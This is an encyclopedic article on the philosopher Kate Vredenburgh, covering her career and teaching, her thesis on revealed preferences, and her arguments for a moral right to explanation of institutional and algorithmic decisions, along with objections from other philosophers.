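# Kate Vredenburgh: Philosopher of Explanation and Algorithmic Decision-Making

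## Education, posts and teaching, 2005 to 2026

Kate Vredenburgh is a philosopher and associate professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), where she belongs to the Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method. She became known for arguing that people have a moral right to explanations when powerful institutions make decisions about them. Her fields are the philosophy of social science, political philosophy and the philosophy of artificial intelligence, and LSE's page *Dr Kate Vredenburgh* lists her research interests as explainable AI, institutional transparency, the philosophy of work, egalitarianism and fair allocation. Before she worked on algorithms, she wrote her doctorate on whether economists explain anything when they say that people choose what they prefer.

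Vredenburgh took a BA in philosophy and English literature at Gettysburg College (2005 to 2009), then the BPhil, Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy, which she finished in 2011 with a thesis on what a speaker must know or believe to assert something properly. She then studied at Harvard, where she received a master's degree in 2014 and a PhD in 2019. Her *Kate Vredenburgh Curriculum Vitae* (2018) lists a good deal of graduate coursework in economics, including microeconomics, behavioural economics and a seminar on utility with the economists Amartya Sen and Eric Maskin and the mathematician Barry Mazur. Ned Hall chaired her thesis committee, whose other members were Susanna Rinard, Lucas Stanczyk and Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science at New York University, where she was a visiting student in autumn 2016.

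Vredenburgh accepted a permanent job at the London School of Economics (LSE) before she received her doctorate. According to Harvard University's *Kate Vredenburgh accepts position at London School of Economics* (2019), she had accepted by March 2019 and arranged to start in 2020, after a postdoctoral year at Stanford. At Stanford, she held a fellowship that the Institute for Human-Centered AI ran jointly with the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. LSE announced that she would join as an assistant professor in September 2020. She was still an assistant professor in March 2024, when she appeared with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at LSE's public event *The politics and philosophy of AI* (2024), so her promotion came later.

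She has also worked outside universities, and by October 2018 she was advising technology companies on ethics through the consultancy Principia. Principia's profile, *Kate Vredenburgh*, lists her as a senior associate and says she has been a visiting scientist with Meta's Responsible AI team. The profile still calls her an assistant professor, which suggests that she was at Meta before her promotion. St John's College, Cambridge, reports in *Professor Kate Vredenburgh* that a fellowship from the public funder UKRI supports her current research on AI and workers' autonomy from 2024 to 2028.

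### The thesis: do preferences explain choices?

Vredenburgh's thesis was called "The Explanatory Role of Preferences in the Social Sciences". Social scientists use preferences to explain segregation, stock market crashes and election results. They also use them to justify things, as when an economist calls a policy optimal because it gives people more of what they prefer. Yet they disagree about what a preference is. Most people would call it a state of mind, but economists in the revealed preference tradition, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, define it by behaviour alone. On their definition, to prefer one thing to another is to choose it, or to be disposed to choose it, when both are available. Vredenburgh remarks in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023) that the name "revealed preference" is misleading, because it suggests that choices are evidence of something hidden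 in the mind, while the definition includes nothing beyond choices and dispositions to choose.

A shopper has £10 a week to spend on fruit. In the first week apples cost £1 each and oranges £2, and she buys six apples and two oranges. She could have bought two apples and four oranges for the same £10, so she has revealed a preference for the apple basket over the orange basket. In the second week apples rise to £3 and oranges fall to £1. The apple basket would now cost £20, and she buys the orange basket, which costs exactly £10. Her choices are consistent because she could not afford the apple basket. But if the first week's prices returned and she still bought the orange basket, she would break Samuelson's consistency rule, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Under this rule, someone who once chose the apple basket when she could have bought the orange one may buy the orange basket only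 when she can't afford the apple one. None of this depends on whether she likes apples, her child does, or her doctor recommended them.

If we ask why she bought the apple basket in the first week, the economist answers that she preferred it. But if preferring it just means choosing it, the answer is only that she bought the apple basket because she bought it. Vredenburgh calls this the no self-explanation objection. The causal explanation objection is that a scientific theory should, all else equal, identify causes, and a summary of someone's purchases does not cause them. Even defenders of revealed preference have conceded the causal point. The economist Ken Binmore, a staunch defender, holds that it is a fallacy to think a person picks an option because its utility is higher; economists assign the higher utility because the person picks it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a leading critic,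 agrees that revealed preferences cannot cause choices and concludes that economists need mental preferences.

In an earlier reply, *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2020), Vredenburgh argued that both objections assume what she calls a constraint-based view of explanation. She argued that the revealed preference theorist should reject this view in favour of a unificationist one, on which explaining a fact means showing that it follows, together with many other facts, from a few patterns. Suppose the shopper keeps her receipts for a year of weekly purchases, each made at a different set of prices. If a single ranking of baskets, combined with her budget and each week's prices, yields all fifty-two purchases, then an economist who cites the ranking has explained them in the unificationist's sense. Citing the ranking does more than restate the first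 week's purchase, because the ranking also accounts for the other fifty-one. A unificationist explanation does not have to identify causes.

How much this helps depends on how attractive one finds unificationism. With only one receipt, there is nothing to unify, and the circularity returns. The account also has an old problem with direction. One can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow as easily as the reverse, but only the flagpole explains the shadow. And a critic who thinks the aim of social science is to find causes will feel that Vredenburgh has changed the standard instead of meeting it.

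In the 2023 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Vredenburgh meets the causal demand directly, using a strategy she had already sketched in her thesis. It relies on the interventionist account of explanation, which she takes mainly from the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, we explain an outcome by saying what would change it, and one thing causes another if altering the first, while holding everything else fixed, would alter the second. Vredenburgh also treats a preference as a disposition, so it covers what the shopper *would* buy as well as what she did buy. If the shopper's disposition changed so that she took the orange basket at the first week's prices, while her £10 and the prices stayed the same, she would carry home a different basket. The disposition is therefore a cause by the interventionist test.

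Vredenburgh's own example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation, in which two groups (she calls them dogs and cats) live on a grid, at most one to a cell. Each animal follows a simple rule. For example, a dog with a tolerance threshold of 0.4 stays where it is if at least 40 per cent of its neighbours are dogs, and otherwise moves to the closest empty cell that meets its threshold. When the groups are about the same size and share a threshold, the grid stays randomly mixed if the threshold is below one third and becomes segregated if it is above one third. The model includes no motives, only a rule for staying or moving, yet changing that rule changes the pattern of the whole grid.

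Vredenburgh follows Woodward in requiring only that such a change be logically possible, even if nobody could carry it out in real life. A school programme meant to make people more tolerant, for example, would make some more tolerant and others less, and would alter much else. But if interventions had to be practically possible, she points out, we could not say that the position of the moon affects the tides, since nobody can move the moon.

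She gives some ground on single choices. If we want to know why one person picked one option, she allows that a psychological explanation will often do better, because a person's reasons also bear on options she has not yet met. (If the shopper buys apples because her child likes sweet fruit, that tells us something about what she will do when pears arrive.) Vredenburgh's claim is about patterns across many people, and there she thinks behavioural preferences sometimes explain *better* than mental ones. She gives three conditions under which this can happen:

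- Different states of mind produce the same behaviour. In a segregating city some residents may be racist, while others may be happy in the minority so long as 40 per cent of their neighbours resemble them. If they all move under the same circumstances, the differences in motive make no difference to the pattern.
- Researchers cannot cleanly separate the person from the surroundings, as in some models of financial markets, where prices carry the information and traders respond by simple rules.
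- The surroundings leave little room for choice. A firm in a competitive market must seek profit to survive, whatever its managers happen to want.

She illustrates the last two conditions with a parable from the social scientist Herbert Simon. An ant takes a crooked path across a beach, mostly because the beach is complex.

Hausman also objects that the account still relies on beliefs. Schelling's dogs can only follow their rule if they have beliefs about which neighbours are dogs, and Hausman holds that only a mental preference can combine with a belief to produce a choice. Vredenburgh answers that science should settle this and that we shouldn't assume it in advance. A harder objection, which she credits to the philosopher Christian List, comes from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, other mental states and behaviour. If so, a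 disposition that many different psychologies can produce may simply be a mental state, described coarsely. She replies that functionalism risks finding minds where there are none, though she admits that some functionalists accept that consequence. Her better reply is that in the market and ant cases the disposition belongs partly to the environment, so it cannot be a state of anyone's mind. But this narrows the defence, which works best where circumstances largely determine the choice. A shopper idly deciding between apples and oranges is close to the worst case for it. Vredenburgh draws the suitably modest conclusion that the demand for causes gives no reason to bar revealed preferences from social science completely.

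The other half of the thesis concerned preferences as justifications. Her case study was matching, the branch of economics that designs procedures for assigning people to places, such as pupils to schools. Vredenburgh argued that the designers of these procedures pursue goals besides satisfying preferences, and are right to do so, although philosophers often portray welfare economists as caring only about preferences. These goals include affirmative action and avoiding "justified envy", where someone misses a place she wanted while a person with a weaker claim to it gets in. She wanted economists to pursue such goals more systematically, by building people's reasons into their models alongside their preferences.

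### Embedded EthiCS

While she was writing about preferences, Vredenburgh also taught ethics in computer science courses through Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard programme. Each philosopher in the programme designs an ethics module for a particular course and teaches it in that classroom, so that students consider the moral questions alongside the technical material. In Stanford HAI's interview *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), she said the aim was to show students either that they were making moral assumptions in their research or that the technology they were building had serious effects on society which they needed to consider.

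In her 2018 CV, Vredenburgh lists ethics modules for nine courses over two academic years, 2017 to 2019: applied algebra, networks, machine learning, autonomous robot systems, big data systems, data science, AI, economics and computing, and a graduate course on topics where computer science meets economics. The two courses on economics were closer to her own work, and in November 2018 she also gave a guest lecture on the ethics of market design to economics students. Harvard had given her its Derek C. Bok Award for graduate student teaching in 2016.

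She then helped to write up the programme for other universities. In 2019, she and colleagues including the computer scientist Barbara Grosz published "Embedded EthiCS: Integrating Ethics Across CS Education" in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the paper's premise is that a technology's design can have profound social implications, so computing is not value-neutral even where it has clearly improved life.

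By her own account, this teaching changed the direction of her research. She told Stanford HAI that she knew little about computer science when she joined the programme, and that the computer scientists were just as puzzled about what ethicists did. She came away thinking that moral judgement about a technology requires understanding in detail how it works, and that many topics would never have occurred to her otherwise. The dates in her CV mostly fit this account. In March 2018, during the first academic year of the modules she lists, she gave a talk on the right to explanation at the University of California, Irvine. But she had co-presented a session on the ethics of big data at an MIT outreach day in April 2017, before that year began, so the modules may have deepened an existing interest.

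### Teaching at LSE

For 2020/21, her department at LSE first assigned her courses in her older subjects, the philosophy of the social sciences and the philosophy of economics. By 2023/24 she was responsible for *The Ethics of Data and AI*, an undergraduate course required for students on the BSc in Politics and Data Science. Its suggested questions include what intelligence is in humans, animals and machines, whether technology can be racist, and why it matters morally that people can understand a "black box" system, one whose inner workings they cannot follow. The reading list includes papers on whether big data improves prediction and a textbook on fairness in machine learning.

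In the same year she taught the master's course of the same name, *The Ethics of Data and AI*. Alessandra Basso took it over in 2024/25, when 47 students enrolled, and LSE lists Basso and Vredenburgh as joint convenors for 2025/26. The assessment changed from two essays in 2023/24 to a two-hour exam and a group presentation in 2025/26.

Vredenburgh also teaches people outside the degree programmes. She and Thomas Ferretti provided content for LSE's *Ethics of AI* (2023), a three-week online masterclass led by Paola Romero. Vredenburgh now convenes the course, and a session for professionals who use or oversee AI began on 16 November 2026. In the current version, participants work through cases, including some about who is accountable for a decision made with AI's help and how a companion chatbot might manipulate its user.

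She is also among the lead faculty of LSE's summer school course *The Ethics of Data and Artificial Intelligence*, which assumes no background in philosophy or computing. In the 2023 outline, she gives the opening lecture, on justice and the control of technology, which covers whether technology is ever neutral and who should have power over it. A later lecture is on explainable AI, the attempt to make complex models understandable to people, and its assigned readings include her article "The Right to Explanation".

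## The argument for a right to explanation, 2018 to 2022

Vredenburgh set out her argument in *The Right to Explanation*, published in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* online in 2021 and in print in 2022. On her account, decision-makers must explain the rules behind a decision and the reasons or causes that bear on it. The right is moral, so people could have it even where no law grants it.

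She begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Two officers arrest Josef K. in his bedroom on his thirtieth birthday. He never learns the charge or the rules of the court, and he is executed on the eve of his thirty-first birthday. Vredenburgh thinks the story is horrifying because Josef K.'s punishment seems arbitrary and inevitable. It seems arbitrary because he could not have obeyed rules he did not know, and inevitable because he cannot contest a charge nobody will state.

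Her real case comes from Washington, D.C., which introduced a teacher evaluation system called IMPACT in 2009. The research firm Mathematica built a "value-added" model for it, which estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test scores. Vredenburgh relies on the account in *Weapons of Math Destruction* by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2017). According to O'Neil, the district fired 206 teachers with low IMPACT scores at the end of the 2010–11 school year. One of them, Sarah Wysocki, had excellent reviews from her principal and from parents. Another teacher, Sarah Bax, spent months asking an administrator for details of the model, and he told her to wait for a technical report. She asked him how he could justify judging people by a measure he could not explain.

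In a reply published by Mathematica, a researcher who had built value-added models for the district denied that the model was secret, citing five technical reports that documented it from 2010 to 2014. He added that the score made up half of a teacher's evaluation at first and 35 per cent later, and that only about a fifth of teachers received one. The reports weaken the charge of secrecy but do little harm to Vredenburgh's argument, because a technical report is not much use to a dismissed teacher who can't follow it. The model also produced errors worth contesting. Ujifusa (2014) reported in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in ‘Value Added’ Scores* that 44 of the 440 teachers evaluated with it in 2012–13 had received the wrong rating, 22 too low and 22 too high. The district had fired one teacher because of the miscalculation and was trying to reinstate them.

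Vredenburgh's argument covers officials as well as software, because a bureaucracy can be as hard to understand as an algorithm. Josef K.'s court in Kafka's *The Trial* is one example.

### Scanlon's test for a right

Plenty of things would be good for people without being theirs by right. To show that explanation is a right, Vredenburgh uses an account from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as limits on what individuals and institutions may decide to do. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, sets out the justification Scanlon asked for in an early essay. One must say what would happen without the right, argue that this would be unacceptable, and show that the right would change it. Darwall notes that Scanlon also wanted the change to come at low cost. In Vredenburgh's version, a proposed right must meet three conditions:

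- It protects a morally weighty interest that many people share and that is under threat.
- It is necessary, meaning that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its cost is tolerable.

She takes the meaning of "tolerable" from Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that a rule is justified only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Suppose a scoring system saves a city a great deal of money but leaves a few wrongly dismissed teachers unable to find out why. Its total benefits might still outweigh its harms, but a contractualist instead compares each teacher's complaint with the complaint of anyone who would bear the burden of explaining. Vredenburgh told Stanford HAI in 2020 that the strength of calling something a right is that one person can object that a system violates her rights even if it is better overall.

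The right must also be a *claim right*, one that puts a duty on someone else. If people were merely free to ask for explanations, decision-makers could refuse, and the people subject to their decisions would be no better protected than before.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh wants to protect an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. It consists of three abilities, and a Washington teacher would have reason to want each of them. Representation is having a say in the rules, such as whether test scores should count for half of an evaluation. Agency is being able to plan around the rules, for example by knowing what to do this year to earn a good rating. Accountability is being able to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Agency depends partly on accountability, since a teacher has little reason to spend years improving her work if a calculation error can end her career and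 she can't correct it.

Vredenburgh argues that informed self-advocacy matters where people live under large hierarchies that they cannot reasonably avoid. She does not claim that everyone in every society has this interest, and she compares it to the interest in fair access to credit, which matters where people need private property to carry out their plans. People with authority in a hierarchy may use it unfairly. They also know too little about the people affected, who in turn know too little about the rules. A defendant cannot leave a criminal court the way a member can leave a book club with baffling rules. Vredenburgh extends the point to institutions that distribute goods people can hardly do without, including private employers.

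She argues that legitimacy and fairness in such institutions depend on informed self-advocacy. We ordinarily think punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to avoid it by obeying the law. And a competition for jobs is hardly fair if only some applicants know what the employer is looking for.

### Which explanation serves which purpose

To work out what information would give people these abilities, Vredenburgh distinguishes three kinds of explanation. An *intentional* explanation gives a person's motives for acting, a *causal* explanation says what brought something about, and a *normative* explanation gives the reasons that count in favour of a rule or decision. If an official denies someone a benefit, the official's motive may be to meet a target, the cause may be a missing form, and the reason for requiring the form may be the need to verify people's income. Vredenburgh argues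 that people are usually owed normative and causal explanations, stated in terms of the relevant rules, but do not usually need to know the official's motives.

Normative explanations serve representation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all data equally. Vredenburgh asks us to imagine that it had only asked people whether to keep such a rule. Many would not have understood the question, let alone known what to consider in answering it. Given the proposed rule and the main reasons for it, they could at least begin to ask how those reasons bear on their own interests. The explanation does not have to convince everybody, as long as it gives people reasons they can argue with.

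Accountability also calls for normative explanations, because to contest a decision one needs to know why the decision-maker thought it appropriate.

Vredenburgh argues that people need causal explanations to exercise agency. She departs from a common proposal in computer science to tell people what change in their data would have changed the model's output. Suppose a lender refuses Ana a loan, and its model would have approved her with one fewer store card. She can cancel a card, but that may not make her more likely to repay. Vredenburgh would have the lender tell her what generally leads borrowers to repay and which of those causes its rules favour. The lender can know these facts about a population without reconstructing how the model reached its decision about Ana.

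This also discourages people from gaming the system. A university that learns that a ranking counts its recreational facilities may build a gym and do little else for its students. If it learns what causes students to do well, it has a reason to work on that.

But Ana wants the loan, and the model may not base its scores on what causes people to repay. If the model penalises store cards for no good reason, she could reduce her debts and still be refused. Vredenburgh also requires the lender to state its rules, which helps provided the stated rules match what the model does.

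### Why evidence is not enough

A critic could accept all this and still doubt that explanations are *necessary*, because people may only need evidence that something has gone wrong, which is often easier to provide. Vredenburgh tests this with the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for hourly jobs for which he was qualified. Seven companies turned him down, according to ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?*. Job personality tests ask applicants whether they agree with statements like "I am always happy". A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest rating. His father, a lawyer, then filed discrimination charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against workplace discrimination.

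Vredenburgh argues that applicants need explanations, even though nobody had explained the rejections to Behm and a single piece of evidence was enough to start a case. She thinks most applicants like him whose fathers are not lawyers would never have complained, because a "red" score means little to someone who does not know what the test is supposed to measure or why an employer would care. She gives the similar example of an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. The applicant can't object that the score is a poor sign of trustworthiness unless she also learns that the employer treats it as one.

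The credit example is convincing. The Behm case is less clear. Behm had a lawyer in the family and other applicants like him did not, so one could conclude that they needed legal help more than an explanation. Vredenburgh's eventual proposal includes both. She also says in a footnote that the case doesn't show that employers must explain all or most of their hiring decisions.

### The cost dilemma

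The remaining condition is cost, and Vredenburgh considers a dilemma about it raised by a reviewer. Explanations have to be both true and understandable, but one simple enough for anyone to follow may leave out what matters, and an accurate one may be useful only to experts and people who can afford to hire them. Tailoring an explanation to each person would avoid both problems, but decision-makers would then have to collect a great deal of data about individuals and document every small step, which would cost too much.

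Vredenburgh begins her answer by asking only for a high-level description of the rules that connect a system's inputs to its outputs. Following the philosopher Kathleen Creel, she distinguishes knowing these general rules from knowing how the code carries them out or how the program ran on one occasion. For a neural network too complex to read directly, researchers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and check on new cases whether the two models agree. The institution can then keep using the complex system to decide and use the simple one to explain. As evidence that the burden is bearable, she points out that the law already requires similar things. Under UK guidance on workplace discipline, for example, employers should have clear rules and record the reasons for any action they take.

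Vredenburgh argues that knowing a general rule can help someone correct a mistake in her own case. Her example is an Australian scheme, now known as robodebt, which sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare benefits. Their entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the system spread their annual income evenly across the year.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. The system divides her yearly income of 26,000 dollars by 26 and applies the average, 1,000 dollars, to every fortnight, including those when she had no job. If the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and nobody earning 900 or more can claim it (figures chosen to keep the sums easy), the system will classify her as ineligible throughout and bill her for 13 × 500 = 6,500 dollars, though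 she owes nothing. In her manuscript, Vredenburgh describes the system as dividing by 24, but a year has 26 fortnights, and using 24 would make the error larger by raising the average to about 1,083 dollars.

Once this person knows that the system averages her income, she can find the mistake with her own payslips, without seeing her file or learning what any official was thinking. Her situation was not unusual. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a Royal Commission, reports at Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, under 3 per cent of those on youth payments and between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments had a stable income across the year.

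But knowing the rule did not stop the scheme. The debt notices continued after Whiteford wrote about averaging in 2017. The government admitted that the scheme was unlawful only after one recipient, Deanna Amato, brought a test case in 2019. It ended the scheme in 2020. In June 2026 a court approved a settlement of A$475 million for about 125,000 people, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

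Vredenburgh acknowledges this limit. She writes that an explanation is of little use without a process of appeal, and that people gain little from an appeals process if they cannot tell whether they should appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended much the same combination for automated decisions: a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of how the process works, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine.

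General rules help less against discrimination, which is hard to detect in any one decision. Vredenburgh would let evidence of it trigger the demand for an explanation, as US discrimination law does. The EEOC looks for protected groups whose selection rate is below about 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants but 30 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's, and the employer may have to justify its hiring procedure.

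### Free experts

Even simple rules take time to understand, and people have other things to do, so Vredenburgh argues that institutions should also give them access to free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated decisions about welfare eligibility, applicants received notices that they had failed to cooperate. Previously they could have called a caseworker, who might have told them that a signature was missing, but under the new system they had nobody to call.

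An expert of this kind is cheaper than a personalised explanation, because she mainly needs to know how the institution works and can use that knowledge for everyone she advises. She may also notice patterns that no individual could see. If several people like Behm came to her, she might suspect the personality test long before any of them did. Vredenburgh thinks even a just society would need such experts, since some people, such as lawyers, learn how institutions work as part of their jobs, while others, such as plumbers, don't.

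This does much to resolve the dilemma, but it moves much of the cost from writing explanations to employing people. Vredenburgh argues that the cost is tolerable but does not estimate it, and it might be too high for a welfare office with a thousand claimants for each caseworker.

### When to rule out opaque systems

Some systems may be so complex that any simple account of them is partly false. A misleading account could make people think they understand a system when they don't, which would make unfair decisions easier to hide. Vredenburgh doubts that many cases would be too hard for free experts, but she accepts that some will be. She does not want to ban all such systems, because an accurate but complex algorithm can sometimes distribute things more fairly. To judge these cases, she starts with the stakes and what the institution is distributing.

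The right does not apply when the stakes are low. When they are high and the institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, as criminal courts and welfare offices do, the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to follow the rules. The case for human experts is also strongest in these cases. When the stakes are high but the institution distributes benefits, more abstract explanations may be enough. Job applicants need roughly equal chances to understand the criteria, even if nobody understands them fully. Vredenburgh suggests that AI systems could answer most of their questions, leaving human experts to help with appeals.

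She then asks how much people in a given society depend on informed self-advocacy. Where incomes are very unequal and poorer people need loans to pay for education, a mistake in a loan application does more damage, and lenders owe a more personal explanation. If the government required banks to use several different scoring models, it would matter less whether an applicant understood any one of them.

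Vredenburgh's argument depends a good deal on whether we classify what an institution distributes as an entitlement or a benefit. She treats credit as an entitlement, and notes that US law requires lenders to give their main reasons whenever they refuse it. She treats a job as a benefit, and says that a single application has lower stakes. But a loan looks like a benefit too, and someone refused by one bank can often try another. Behm's experience also suggests that looking at a single application can understate the stakes, since companies that used personality tests kept turning him down. Her point about varied criteria helps address this, because each employer has more to explain if many of them judge people in the same way.

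Vredenburgh also warns that explanation is sometimes the wrong remedy. If there are very few routes into a good career, people will need detailed and expensive advice on how to follow one. It may be better to create more routes, so that less depends on the advice.

### The 2020 interview

Vredenburgh had put several of these ideas more plainly in her interview with Stanford HAI, a year before the article appeared. She said that the EU's data protection law had led her to ask what an explanation of an automated decision would be. She also conceded that people barely have time for their laundry, let alone for studying algorithms. So she suggested that each of us might have a fiduciary representative for our data, with a duty to act in our interest, whom we could ask why something was happening to us.

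She also thought that duties would differ by domain. The criminal law has to be clear, because people need to know how to avoid arrest. In hiring, society seems to have decided that fewer explanations are needed, perhaps because it values efficiency in the private sector. An employer might owe a rejected applicant only a broad outline of the reasons. She did not say that society was right. She wanted people to work out what matters most morally in each domain and what information that requires.

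The interviewer asked whether a duty to explain would encourage engineers to build better systems. Vredenburgh agreed that it would, but said people can focus too much on whether an algorithm is transparent, when the most important question is sometimes whether anyone should be building it at all. In Washington, a clear explanation of the value-added model would have shown Sarah Bax how the district calculated the scores, but she could still have asked whether it should be firing teachers because of them.

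## A second argument for explanations, and the objections raised since 2022

In her 2021 argument, Vredenburgh treats explanations as tools that help people plan, complain and have a say. In *Freedom at Work*, published in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* in 2022, she argues that explanations would matter even if people had no such use for them. The paper appeared in an issue on data and AI that she edited with the philosophers Annette Zimmermann and Seth Lazar.

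Vredenburgh asks us to imagine living in an unjust society where a trustworthy, all-knowing oracle says that it will be just within five years. Five years later, an algorithm allocates benefits and burdens and administers the laws. We know from the oracle that the society is now just, but the system is too complex for any human to understand why. She stipulates that the society is perfectly just, so nobody has an unfair decision to contest. She expects many readers to feel that something is still wrong.

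### Understanding one's place in an institution

Vredenburgh explains this feeling with Hegel's idea of *social freedom*, which means being at home in one's society. Its objective part is that institutions secure the conditions of everyone's freedom. Its subjective part is that people can see this and so identify with the roles that institutions give them. People in the oracle's society have only the objective part.

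They lack what Vredenburgh calls an appropriate *practical orientation*, a considered stance towards one's society that fits what the society is really like and guides how one acts in it. The stance can range from endorsement to opposition. Vredenburgh thinks it is better to know that an institution is unjust, just as it is better to know that someone is pretending to be your friend for personal gain. People suffer from subjective *alienation* when something systematically prevents them from working out whether their institutions deserve their support. This can happen in a good society as well as a bad one.

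The oracle's word is not enough, because a stance held by luck or habit does not rest on reasons the person can give. She also can't work out what to do in new situations from a bare fact. Suppose a teacher knows only that her school system is just. Her job description can't cover everything that happens in a classroom, and she needs to know what the school is for and how it works to fill the gaps well. Vredenburgh mentions the philosopher Sally Haslanger's example of a school district that fails pupils who are late more than nine times in a term. The district wanted to improve attendance, but the rule hurt poorer pupils who relied on buses that ran late. A teacher who understood this would have a reason to oppose the rule.

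On this view, having the explanation is part of having the right stance. An *affirmative* explanation of compulsory schooling shows why it is good for children to spend years in class, and a pupil who grasps it can live her school days more freely. An *undermining* explanation might show how the quality of her schooling depends on her race and class. Vredenburgh asks only that institutions make explanations available, because making everyone understand them could cost too much and intrude on people who would rather think about something else.

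All this makes explanations valuable, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a right to them. People may also have more pressing complaints about their jobs. Vredenburgh raises this worry herself, noting that shop workers now learn their hours from software the night before and that employers monitor keystrokes. Transparency can't make it rational to identify with a job that has a bad purpose or none. She answers that an accurate view of a bad job is still worth having, and that understanding helps people think about how AI could serve workers better. She adds that workers have a basis for acting together when they see that the same structure shapes all their lives. This last reason would probably persuade a warehouse worker most, but it again makes explanation valuable as a means to something else.

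### Isolation and control at work

Vredenburgh thinks technical opacity, where a model is so complex that even experts cannot explain its outputs, is not the most serious threat from opaque AI, although much of the writing on the subject concerns it. Her reason is that people often need to know only what a system is for. For example, if nobody's freedom before trial should depend on money, a defendant does not need to know why an algorithm set her bail at a particular sum. When people do need details, knowing the system's general rules is usually enough. Indiana's automated welfare system counted any paperwork error as a "failure to cooperate", and the number of denied applications doubled to over a million in three years. Vredenburgh argues that knowing this rule helps reveal that the system's function was to police and punish poor residents.

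These examples involve institutions that deserve criticism, which makes technical opacity look less important than it is. A bad purpose is enough to condemn a system, but endorsing one also requires that it serve a good purpose well. In the oracle's society, people could know that the algorithm was meant to bring about justice and still not understand why its decisions were just. So technical opacity may be a bigger problem in decent institutions than Vredenburgh allows.

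Vredenburgh is more worried about isolation. Her example is Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad whom Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri describe in their book *Ghost Work*. Uber's software compares a driver's selfie with his photo on record. If he has shaved off his beard, the software may flag a mismatch, and a platform pays someone like Ayesha to judge whether both pictures show the same man. Other workers label images without knowing that they are helping to build a database or what it is for. They usually work alone, often with no manager to ask and no way to talk to each other on the platform. Even with a perfect explanation of the face-matching model, Ayesha would not know what happens to the driver if she answers no.

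The gig economy is the most dramatic case but not a typical one. Vredenburgh cites a 2019 World Bank estimate that it accounted for 6 per cent of the world's labour force. She also notes that Gray and Suri found more cooperation than one might expect, with workers sharing tips on messaging apps and online forums.

Her concern about control applies to more workplaces. When schools rely heavily on standardised tests, being a good teacher may come to mean raising scores. Vredenburgh thinks AI makes this kind of change more likely. Suppose an employer wants staff who will stay. Its data scientists need something they can measure, so they train a model to predict who will remain for at least five years. The model doesn't account for the employer's other goals, and if many firms use it, they will all apply the same narrow idea of a good employee. Workers may then have to meet criteria that make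 no sense to them.

Managers can also use software to steer people indirectly. Vredenburgh cites research showing that Uber hid the destination and fare until a driver accepted a ride, and used misleading messages about demand to encourage drivers to work. A driver who gets an automated nudge, unlike one who gets an order from a manager, may not know whom to ask for a reason.

Following the philosopher G. A. Cohen, Vredenburgh distinguishes two ways workers experience alienation. Some work like automatons, without knowing why they do what they do. Others feel divided because their jobs require them to act against their own values. The sociological studies she cites are good evidence that employers and platforms use these methods, but weaker evidence that workers understood their jobs better before. As she admits, many managers never explained their orders either.

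### Whether machines make a difference

Most critics have addressed the right to explanation itself. To defend it, Vredenburgh must show that it protects a weighty interest, does so better than the alternatives and imposes a tolerable burden. A 2022 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* argues from symmetry that a decision does not create a special right to explanation merely because a machine made it. This challenges anyone who thinks automation is the source of the right.

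Vredenburgh does not think so. The right she defends already covers human officials, and in *The Right to Explanation* she writes that algorithms "just make the stakes more vivid", so she can accept the symmetry. She does say that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, and perhaps stricter, but this is because she thinks algorithms are easier to explain.

There may still be reasons to worry more about machines. Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, points out that automation removes the personal contact through which people can argue their case, and that an algorithm's advice is less likely to make intuitive sense. Following this advice also makes the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. Vredenburgh could use these points to show that automation increases the threat to informed self-advocacy, without claiming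 that it creates a new right.

### Whether anyone can supply the explanations

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Elanor Taylor accepts Vredenburgh's view that the case for a right to explanation must justify the burdens it imposes. She objects to Vredenburgh's premise about those burdens because she doubts that institutions can provide the explanations people want at all.

Taylor starts from the idea that we can at least partly explain a decision by naming something that made a difference to it, at the level of detail the person asking needs. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. Knowing the reason may help her plan, but it doesn't tell her whether the decision was fair. A long loan history might show that people use credit responsibly, or it might only show that they are well off, in which case relying on it could entrench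 inequality. To judge the bank's rule, she needs to know why loan history counts.

Taylor sees three problems with a right to such explanations. In a complex model, it may be impossible to find out reliably what made the difference. A machine also has no reasons of its own, so it makes no sense to ask it to account for itself. Finally, the right would require far more scrutiny of banks, hospitals and police than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers. Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, she thinks that is enough to act on, even if nobody can say why it happens.

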